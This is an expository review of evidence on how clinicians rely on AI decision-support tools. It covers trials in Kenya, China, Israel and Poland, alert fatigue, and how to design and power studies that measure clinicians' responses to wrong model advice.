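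Yao and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 120 US primary care teams to see or not see the results of a model that used electrocardiograms to find people whose hearts pump weakly. Among patients with a positive result, 49.6% had a heart ultrasound if their clinicians could see the result, compared with 38.1% if they could not. Seeing the result raised the share of these patients with a new diagnosis from 14.5% to 19.5%. Half of the patients whose clinicians could see a positive result still had no ultrasound, so the trial may have measured only part of the model's potential benefit, though some clinicians may have had good reasons not to order one.

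### A language model in Kenyan primary care

The largest tests of LLM advice with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes as they wrote them, and displayed green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their decision unchanged.

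*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

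A second trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, focused on patients' health. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

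The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Patients were unevenly split between the groups at some clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted estimate is therefore more credible, but it is weak evidence of benefit because it favours AI only after adjustment and the interval includes no effect.

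The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The control group may also have benefited from AI Consult. Penda's earlier rollout of the tool ended four days before the trial began, so some control clinicians had probably used it and could have remembered its advice.

Expert physicians again rated the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis, treatment and completeness. Better notes may well reflect better care, but clinicians could have improved their notes more than their care, because the software reviewed the notes and let clinicians copy its suggestions into them.

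The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Because most of the advice was good, this suggests that under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance, as in Wu's experiment with GPT-5.4. It may also help explain why the tool made so little difference to patients.

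### A chatbot that questions the patient first

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China that looked directly for signs that doctors were copying an LLM. The chatbot, PreA, asks patients about their symptoms before they see a specialist and writes a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it.

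Tao and colleagues then tested whether a computer could identify from a doctor's notes if the patient had used PreA. It did little better than chance. History, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the groups. They call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

That conclusion is too strong. The specialists read the report on the patient's phone, a design meant to prevent them from copying it into their notes, so the similarity of the notes is partly a result of the set-up. A doctor could also accept PreA's diagnosis and write it down in the usual way. Doctors in the PreA groups left about a quarter to a third of the entries on history, diagnosis and tests blank. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the diagnostic suggestions among the features they valued most, which would be surprising if the suggestions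 had no influence.

Where doctors did write something, their notes disagreed with PreA's report in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. This could mean that PreA was nearly always right or that doctors accepted its errors. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to identify the cases where PreA was wrong and find out what the doctors would have concluded without it.

### Alert fatigue and falling use

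With alert fatigue, clinicians become less likely to respond to alerts as the number of alerts rises, especially when many are wrong or repeated. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 US primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. Alert fatigue leads to under-reliance, such as ignoring a sepsis alarm that is often wrong. The same clinician could also over-rely on a highly accurate image reader by failing to check its output, which is a result of automation complacency.

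Penda's staff put much of their effort into avoiding alert fatigue. The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, which created new problems. In early tests, it gave red alerts when a patient's history lacked details that clinicians there could not realistically record. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger another about a section the clinician was still writing. Advice was awkward to use if it arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient.

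Even after Penda fixed these problems, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Korom and colleagues could see how often those clinicians' visits would have ended with a red alert. In the first month, visits ended with a red alert only slightly less often when clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then introduced coaching, recruited respected colleagues to promote the tool and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved red alerts became much less common.

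The share of visits in the AI group that started with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues think clinicians had learned to avoid mistakes, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. A ranking based on unresolved alerts rewards clinicians for agreeing with the model whether or not it is right. When most of the model's advice is good, this probably improves care on average, but it discourages clinicians from overriding the few dangerous suggestions.

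Doctors' use of a tool can fall sharply even when its advice is good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, that was published in Nature Medicine. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but doctors' use fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it for a patient at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later.

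Yesil blames fatigue during shifts for the fall in use. Fatigue could explain the hourly pattern, but it can't by itself explain a decline over four weeks unless shifts became longer or harder. Doctors may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or decided that it rarely gave them useful information. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have kept it for certain tasks. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham followed accepted more of their software's findings over time, which shows that declining use isn't inevitable. However, that software flagged its findings automatically, so the radiologists didn't have to open it.

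The trial also gives a reason to distrust uncontrolled claims about time saved. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim, made without a comparison group, that SHAKED had shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour. In the trial, patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours. The two reports could both be true, because admission time and total stay are different measures.

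### Colonoscopy after a period with AI

Clinicians who come to depend on a model may perform worse when it is unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect polyps during colonoscopy. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one growth that could become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

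A fall of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But no group of doctors went without AI over the same months, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may have found fewer growths even if they had never used AI.

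The 734 later examinations done with AI weaken the case that lost skill alone explains the fall in detection. The date of the examination determined whether doctors used AI, so these patients should have been similar to those examined without it in the same months. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the original 28.4%, although AI raises the detection rate in most randomised trials. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would also explain part of the fall in examinations done without AI, or the doctors had become worse at the parts of the examination that AI doesn't help with, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel.

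Even if the effect is real, it may not be a lasting loss of skill. Doctors who expect a box to appear around a polyp may search less actively when the AI is off, and could recover after a few weeks without it. Vicente and Matute's experiments left the same question open. The Polish study is a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it is not good evidence of how much skill they lose or for how long.

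### Why patient outcomes rarely reveal caught errors

Suppose two groups of clinicians each treat 5,000 patients with the help of the same model. In each group, the model gives wrong advice on 5% of patients, or 250, and the clinicians would have been right on their own for 150 of them. The first group follows the wrong advice in 10% of those 150 cases and makes 15 extra mistakes, while the second follows it in 40% and makes 60. If one mistake in ten leads to treatment failure, that means about 2 extra failures in the first group and 6 in the second.

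A trial could not detect this difference. If 2% of patients have a treatment failure for other reasons, each group would have about 100 failures, and chance alone could easily raise or lower that number by 20. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, might take more than 100,000 patients.

A larger trial would still not isolate how clinicians respond to wrong advice, because outcomes also depend on how they respond to right advice. Clinicians who accept nearly all of the model's advice may have better results overall than careful ones, as the very trusting doctors did in the earlier example, while harming more of the patients for whom the model is wrong. If clinicians ignore the model, the trial will show no benefit and no harm, which is easy to mistake for evidence that they used it safely.

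Mistakes may also go unnoticed because, for example, a pharmacist stops a wrong prescription or an infection clears without the right drug. Bad outcomes are just as hard to trace to a decision. In the kidney-injury trial, more patients died at two hospitals after alerts that were correct.

Reviewing individual decisions shows more directly how often clinicians reject bad advice, but reliable models make few errors to study. Of the 1,000 red alerts that experts examined in Kenya, only 42 contained advice they considered unsafe or inappropriate. If clinicians had rejected half of those 42, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The sample also contained only red alerts, so it could not show how often clinicians missed a problem because the screen was green.

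## How to design a study of clinicians using a model

A reliable model makes few errors, so researchers who want to know how clinicians handle those errors have to plan for them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) screened 5,850 articles and found 45 studies that tested what makes clinicians do better or worse with a model. Only 13 of the 45 analysed right and wrong advice separately, and only two took place in real clinical care.

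The review leaves out a lot of relevant work. It included only studies with at least 30 participants, which would exclude Rosbach's study of 28 pathology experts and Dratsch's study of 27 radiologists. The search ended in May 2025, and only three of the 45 studies used LLMs.

### Which clinicians and which cases

Clinicians who volunteer for a study of AI may like AI more than their colleagues do. Jackson and colleagues report that clinicians' attitudes to AI usually predicted how readily they accepted its advice, although Vinas and colleagues found no such link among the physicians they studied. If the usual pattern holds, a study of volunteers who like AI will overstate how readily clinicians in general accept its advice.

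A model tends to look more useful when the study participants are trainees rather than specialists. Suppose a model leads everyone to correct half of their mistakes. A trainee who is wrong on 40% of cases gains 20 percentage points of accuracy and a specialist who is wrong on 10% gains 5, though both used the advice equally well. In Jackson's review, six studies found larger gains for less expert clinicians, two found larger gains for experts, and nine found similar gains.

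Researchers usually include a much larger share of patients with the condition than a hospital would see, because studying a rare condition would otherwise require thousands of cases. This raises the proportion of alarms that are true. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital patients, 2% had the condition and 14% of the alarms were true. If half of the cases in an experiment had it, 89% of the same model's alarms would be true. Participants who learn to trust the alarms are right to do so during the experiment, but the same trust would mislead them on a ward.

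### Whether clinicians answer before they see the output

To measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, a study has to record each clinician's answer before showing the model's advice, but answering first may change how clinicians use that advice. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found larger benefits when clinicians saw the model's output alongside the case than when they judged the case first. The one study in Jackson's review that tested the order had a similar result. Both findings combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so, like Everett's trial, they don't show which order is safer when the model is wrong.

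A better experiment would randomly assign some clinicians to answer before seeing the model's output and others to see it from the start, using the same cases. A third group should read the cases twice without the model, to measure how often clinicians change their answers on a second look anyway.

Many experiments have each clinician read some cases with the model and some without it. This takes fewer people than separate groups, because differences in skill between clinicians cancel out. Zhu and colleagues randomly chose which set of cases came first, so that practice would not favour either condition. But randomising the order doesn't fully solve carry-over. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept making the AI's errors after its advice had stopped. If clinicians did the same, their unaided accuracy would fall too, and the model would look less harmful than it was. Using separate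 groups avoids this problem.

### How often the model is wrong

In the US vignette experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, an ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. If a share *p* of the predictions comes from the biased model, then:

average change in accuracy = 2.9 × (1 − *p*) − 11.3 × *p*

The average gain is zero when *p* = 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. An experiment with that mix would show no average effect, even though the model helped in some cases and did considerable harm in others.

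The calculation assumes that each effect stays the same whatever the mix, so clinicians don't become more suspicious as bad predictions become more common. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious. The 20% is the share of predictions from the biased model, not an error rate, because only about half of that model's predictions were wrong. The result is also sensitive to the gain from the ordinary model, the smaller of the two effects. If the true gain were 1 point, the benefit would disappear at 8%, and if it were 5 points, at 31%.

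A study also needs enough wrong predictions to measure how clinicians respond to them. Suppose 100 clinicians each read 50 cases, and the model is wrong on 4% of them. There are 5,000 readings but only 200 wrong predictions. If clinicians are first right in 70% of those, 140 decisions bear on relative self-reliance. For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 140) = 0.083

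That is about 8 percentage points either way, but it assumes that the decisions are independent. If everyone reads the same 50 cases, all 200 wrong predictions come from just two cases, and one of those might contain an error that anybody would spot. Statisticians allow for this kind of clustering by dividing the number of decisions by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (decisions per case − 1) × correlation between decisions on the same case

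With 70 decisions per case and a modest correlation of 0.1 between decisions on the same case, the design effect is 7.9. The 140 decisions then give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 23 percentage points. Even that margin is optimistic, because two cases can't represent the variety of errors a model makes.

A better plan would draw each clinician's 50 cases from a bank of 1,000, including 40 with wrong predictions. Each clinician would still see two wrong predictions, but only three or four of the relevant decisions would come from each of those 40 cases. With the same number of readings, the margin would be about 9 points.

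Comparing two ways of displaying a prediction takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points in relative self-reliance, a researcher needs about 390 relevant decisions in each group, before allowing for clustering. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases, that means about 14,000 readings per group. Raising the error rate to 20% would cut this to about 2,800, but clinicians who see a wrong prediction in one of every five cases may become wary of the model, so the study could understate over-reliance on a dependable one. A researcher could measure this effect by showing one group ten wrong predictions mixed with 40 right ones, and another group the same ten mixed with 190 right ones.

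### What kind of errors the model makes

In 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the researchers controlled the advice instead of using a real model. This can bias the results in either direction. Errors planted in easy cases overstate the harm if the real model fails mostly on cases that clinicians also find hard. Extreme errors, like the overdoses in the Imperial simulation, understate the harm because they are easier to catch than most real ones. Researchers can reduce both biases by copying errors that an audit has found in the real model. They should randomise when the errors appear, because a run of correct predictions at the start may build trust.

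### What other information is available

Participants who see only an image have little to check the model's advice against, so they may rely on it more than they would at work. Written cases leave out what is often the hardest part of a real diagnosis, which is gathering and sorting the relevant facts. Researchers can measure the effect of context by varying it, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the clinical history.

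The group without the model should have the sources clinicians normally use, which the doctors in the Madrid consultations did not have. Otherwise, some of the model's apparent benefit may come simply from having a source to consult.

### Which comparison to make

Most studies compare clinicians who have a model with clinicians who don't. This comparison shows whether the model helps. To measure how much of the model's potential benefit clinicians lost, researchers also need to score the model alone on the same cases.

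A study can compare clinicians using a model with clinicians alone, or with whichever of the clinicians and the model does better alone, and this choice can change the result. The largest recent analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, in medicine and other fields. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people without it (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52 lower). The same researchers' 2024 analysis, which covered studies of mostly older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.64 standard deviations over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better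 of the two.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in the 2024 result, combinations of people and AI outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Medical Economics concludes that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician "tends to make outcomes worse, not better". Worse here means worse than the AI alone, since people with AI still did better on average than people without it. These experiments are also indirect evidence about patients' outcomes. The article counts "at least 20" of the 106 experiments as medical.

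Comparing a combination with the better of two scores is also slightly biased against the combination, because chance affects both scores and the higher one is more likely to have been raised by it.

The averages in *AutoAnalysis* are a poor guide to any particular hospital, because about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. AI agents selected its papers and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each step. The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues leaves out experiments in which researchers made up the AI's advice, such as the one at Imperial.

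Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" to mean that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, while *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) uses it for any improvement over the person alone. The 2026 study reports improvements of 16 to 24 percentage points. People who worked with an LLM in that study did better even on problems it couldn't solve by itself. In a second dataset, where the AI gave one-way advice, people did no better on the problems it got wrong. Results from a study in which clinicians can question a model may therefore not apply to an alert that they can only accept or dismiss.

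Evidence from medicine alone is much less precise. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies. Clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, and their specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it. The overall improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

Few of the many studies of LLMs in medicine usefully compare people working with and without one. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Wang and colleagues searched up to June 2025 and found ten studies that met their criteria for such a comparison. Two of these gave combined scores for diagnosis and management, with an average gain of 4.9 percentage points. The 95% prediction interval,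 the range in which the result of a further study would probably fall, ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

A study is more useful to a hospital if it compares the model with what the hospital would otherwise use, which may be a checklist, a second colleague or a simple alert like the one in the Saudi sepsis trial. The Swedish mammography trial compared AI-supported screening with readings by two radiologists because that was standard practice. A comparison with a single radiologist would probably have made the AI look better, but would have been less useful to a screening programme that already used two.

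### Whether to measure diagnoses, actions or patients' health

Diagnostic accuracy is the easiest outcome to measure, and 33 of the studies in Jackson's review measured clinicians' performance, mostly as accuracy. Accuracy can overstate a model's benefit if the extra diagnoses don't lead to better treatment, and it doesn't show how clinicians reached their answers.

Recording what clinicians do shows more of the process and measures something closer to the harm that a wrong output might cause. Only 18 of the 45 studies did this, and eight of those measured how often clinicians agreed with the model. Agreement rises when clinicians accept more advice, whether right or wrong. Measuring the quality of a treatment decision is harder, because researchers must decide in advance which treatments are acceptable, and specialists often disagree.

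Patients' health is the most important outcome, but a trial can easily miss harm from the few wrong predictions that clinicians follow. Many trials measure something other than patients' health. Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials (81%) had positive results on their main outcome. Most of those outcomes concerned diagnostic yield or performance, so the 81% is not the share of trials in which patients became healthier.

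Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance in the same study. Only five of the 45 studies measured all three. They also recommend following clinicians over time and testing whether feedback on their decisions helps.

### The argument over reliance

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the model's task. They call these measures a "trap". Clinicians often follow only part of a recommendation, which a yes-or-no measure can't record. An experiment may also give the model a role it won't have in practice. An alert that participants found useful in a laboratory won't help on a ward if it appears after the doctor has placed the order.

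Their other objections concern what reliance measures leave out. The model's task may be only a small part of what the clinician is trying to do, and a wrong diagnosis could prompt a test or an earlier follow-up that helps the patient. Clinicians might also use an explanation to talk to a patient or justify a decision to a colleague. Sivaraman and colleagues would have radiologists write their diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient, and would judge a tool partly by how it affects later tasks. They would still use reliance measures, but in more realistic settings.

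Reliance measures expose harmful reversals that other outcomes hide. The experts in Rosbach's study became more accurate on average, but in 38 cases they moved from the correct side of the treatment-related threshold to the wrong one. A study that measured only average accuracy or whether the experts found the tool helpful would have missed these reversals. Wrong advice may sometimes lead to a useful test, and researchers can check for this by recording which tests clinicians order. A useful test is much less likely when the model wrongly labels a scan normal, because that gives the clinician no new reason to investigate.

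Reliance figures need a standard of comparison. *Explain To Decide* (2023) cites a warning against drawing conclusions from them without defining optimal reliance. A relative AI reliance of 60% may be poor if clinicians could easily have recognised the right advice, but good if right and wrong advice looked alike.

When a high-risk decision has a clear right answer, there is a strong case for measuring reliance, and a study should report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance alongside accuracy. Neither ratio should be a target by itself, because clinicians could reach 100% relative AI reliance by always following the model and 100% relative self-reliance by always ignoring it. Sivaraman and colleagues' criticism is stronger for decisions such as fluid doses in sepsis, where several answers may be acceptable. For these decisions, researchers can record how much clinicians changed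 their answers and ask specialists to rate every option, including the compromises.

### Studying behaviour, thought and physiology together

Two radiologists can accept the same wrong prediction for different reasons. One may never have looked at the tumour, while the other may have looked at it and decided that it shouldn't affect the prediction. Training in where to look might help the first radiologist but not the second. *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Tikhomirov and colleagues to study clinicians' behaviour, thinking, and brain and body activity, because decisions alone don't reveal these differences.

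Several studies have combined some of these measures. Festor and colleagues gave physicians a questionnaire about AI, then recorded their doses and eye movements. In the study of reasoning cues, Sivaraman and colleagues had physicians think aloud during each case and then say how useful the AI's information had been. Zhu and colleagues gave participants a standard workload questionnaire after every five cases. That is soon enough for participants to remember the work, but too infrequent to connect the workload with a particular prediction.

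*Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* proposes taking such measures during ordinary work. Clinicians would answer short questions through the day while sensors recorded physiological signs such as heart rate. Researchers would add observations and baseline measures of each person, but only for characteristics that earlier research had linked to the outcome. They could then see, for example, whether clinicians accept more wrong alerts when under stress.

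Physiological signals are hard to interpret. A doctor's heart rate may rise because a prediction is confusing, a patient is deteriorating or the doctor has just climbed the stairs. Questionnaires can help to distinguish these causes, but *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* notes that people misremember their experiences and that their reported trust often doesn't match what they do. Observation can also change behaviour. *Human-AI teaming* describes using unobtrusive cameras and participants who were accustomed to observation, but could not rule out this effect.

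Extra measurements can't make up for a small number of cases in which the model is wrong. A sensible compromise is to record every participant's decisions before and after they see the model's advice, and to track the eye movements of a smaller group or ask them to think aloud. Thinking aloud could make people more careful, so some participants should do the same cases in silence.

### What the reporting guidelines require

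DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI list what researchers must report about a study. Neither tells them how to design one.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers early studies of decision-support models in live clinical care. Researchers must describe the intended users, how those users learned to operate the system, where it fits into their work and whether they used it as planned. They must also report how often users agreed with the system, why users departed from its recommendations and, where relevant, whether its advice changed their minds. The report must include significant errors by the system or its users, any effect of those errors on patients, and an evaluation of how easy the system is to use.

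CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the general checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers must name the algorithm's version and explain how they obtained its input data and handled missing or poor-quality data. They must state what skills users needed, what the system produced and how its output contributed to decisions. They must also describe any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none.

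A trial could meet all of CONSORT-AI's requirements without counting how often clinicians followed wrong advice. DECIDE-AI comes closer because it covers clinicians' agreement with the system, but agreement means little without knowing whether the system was right. Both guidelines appeared before LLMs were common in clinics. A report on an LLM should include the prompts and whether clinicians gave the model their own opinion before it answered, because both affect the answer.

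*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found a persistent gap between what governance rules expect of human oversight and what researchers test. Closing that gap requires studies in which the model is sometimes wrong, though better reporting would make the gap easier to see.

### From audit to monitoring

No single study can answer all of these questions, so a hospital or developer should run a series of studies, starting with those that put no patient at risk.

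| Stage | What it must establish |
|---|---|
| Audit of past records | Whether the model is accurate and well calibrated for local patients, before clinicians have acted on their own suspicions, and where it fails |
| Silent trial | Whether it still works on current patients, and how many alerts staff would receive |
| Reader or vignette experiment | How often clinicians correct their own mistakes with the model, and keep right answers when it is wrong |
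| Simulation | What clinicians do with dangerous advice when they also have a patient, a chart and colleagues to consult |
| Small live study | Whether staff use the model as intended, and what errors and extra work it causes |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better than they would with the hospital's existing practice |
| Monitoring in use | Whether accuracy, reliance and clinicians' unaided skill hold up over time |

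*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that teams run these trials in very different ways. According to Adelaide University, the review also found large differences in what teams measure and a lack of clear guidance. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the value of local evaluation. A silent trial records the mistakes the model makes on the hospital's own patients, so it can also supply realistic errors for the next stage.

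The stages needn't all be large. A simulation with 40 clinicians can reveal a confusing display or a dangerous default, which the developer should fix before anyone pays for a trial with thousands of patients. But a good result at one stage doesn't make the next unnecessary. Clinicians who resist wrong advice in a quiet room may not do so on a night shift, and even if they do, the model may still not improve patients' health.

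Once a model is in use, a hospital should review a sample of both the cases in which clinicians accepted its output and the cases in which they overrode it. Reviewing only the overrides would reveal good advice that clinicians rejected but not bad advice that they followed. The sample should also include patients for whom the model gave no alert, because omission errors occur in those cases.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a more direct test, in which an organisation deliberately gives staff wrong AI advice to see whether they notice. If 100 clinicians each saw a different planted error, the hospital could estimate the share who caught theirs to within about 10 percentage points. Doing this with real patients would be dangerous unless the software revealed the error before anyone could act on it. A safer version would mix past cases into radiologists'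 or pathologists' work, though this would be hard to do at the bedside.

After each update to the model, the hospital should run a new audit and silent trial. If the update changes the display or the kinds of error the model makes, the hospital should also repeat the experiments with clinicians, because they may have learned to watch for mistakes that the new version no longer makes.
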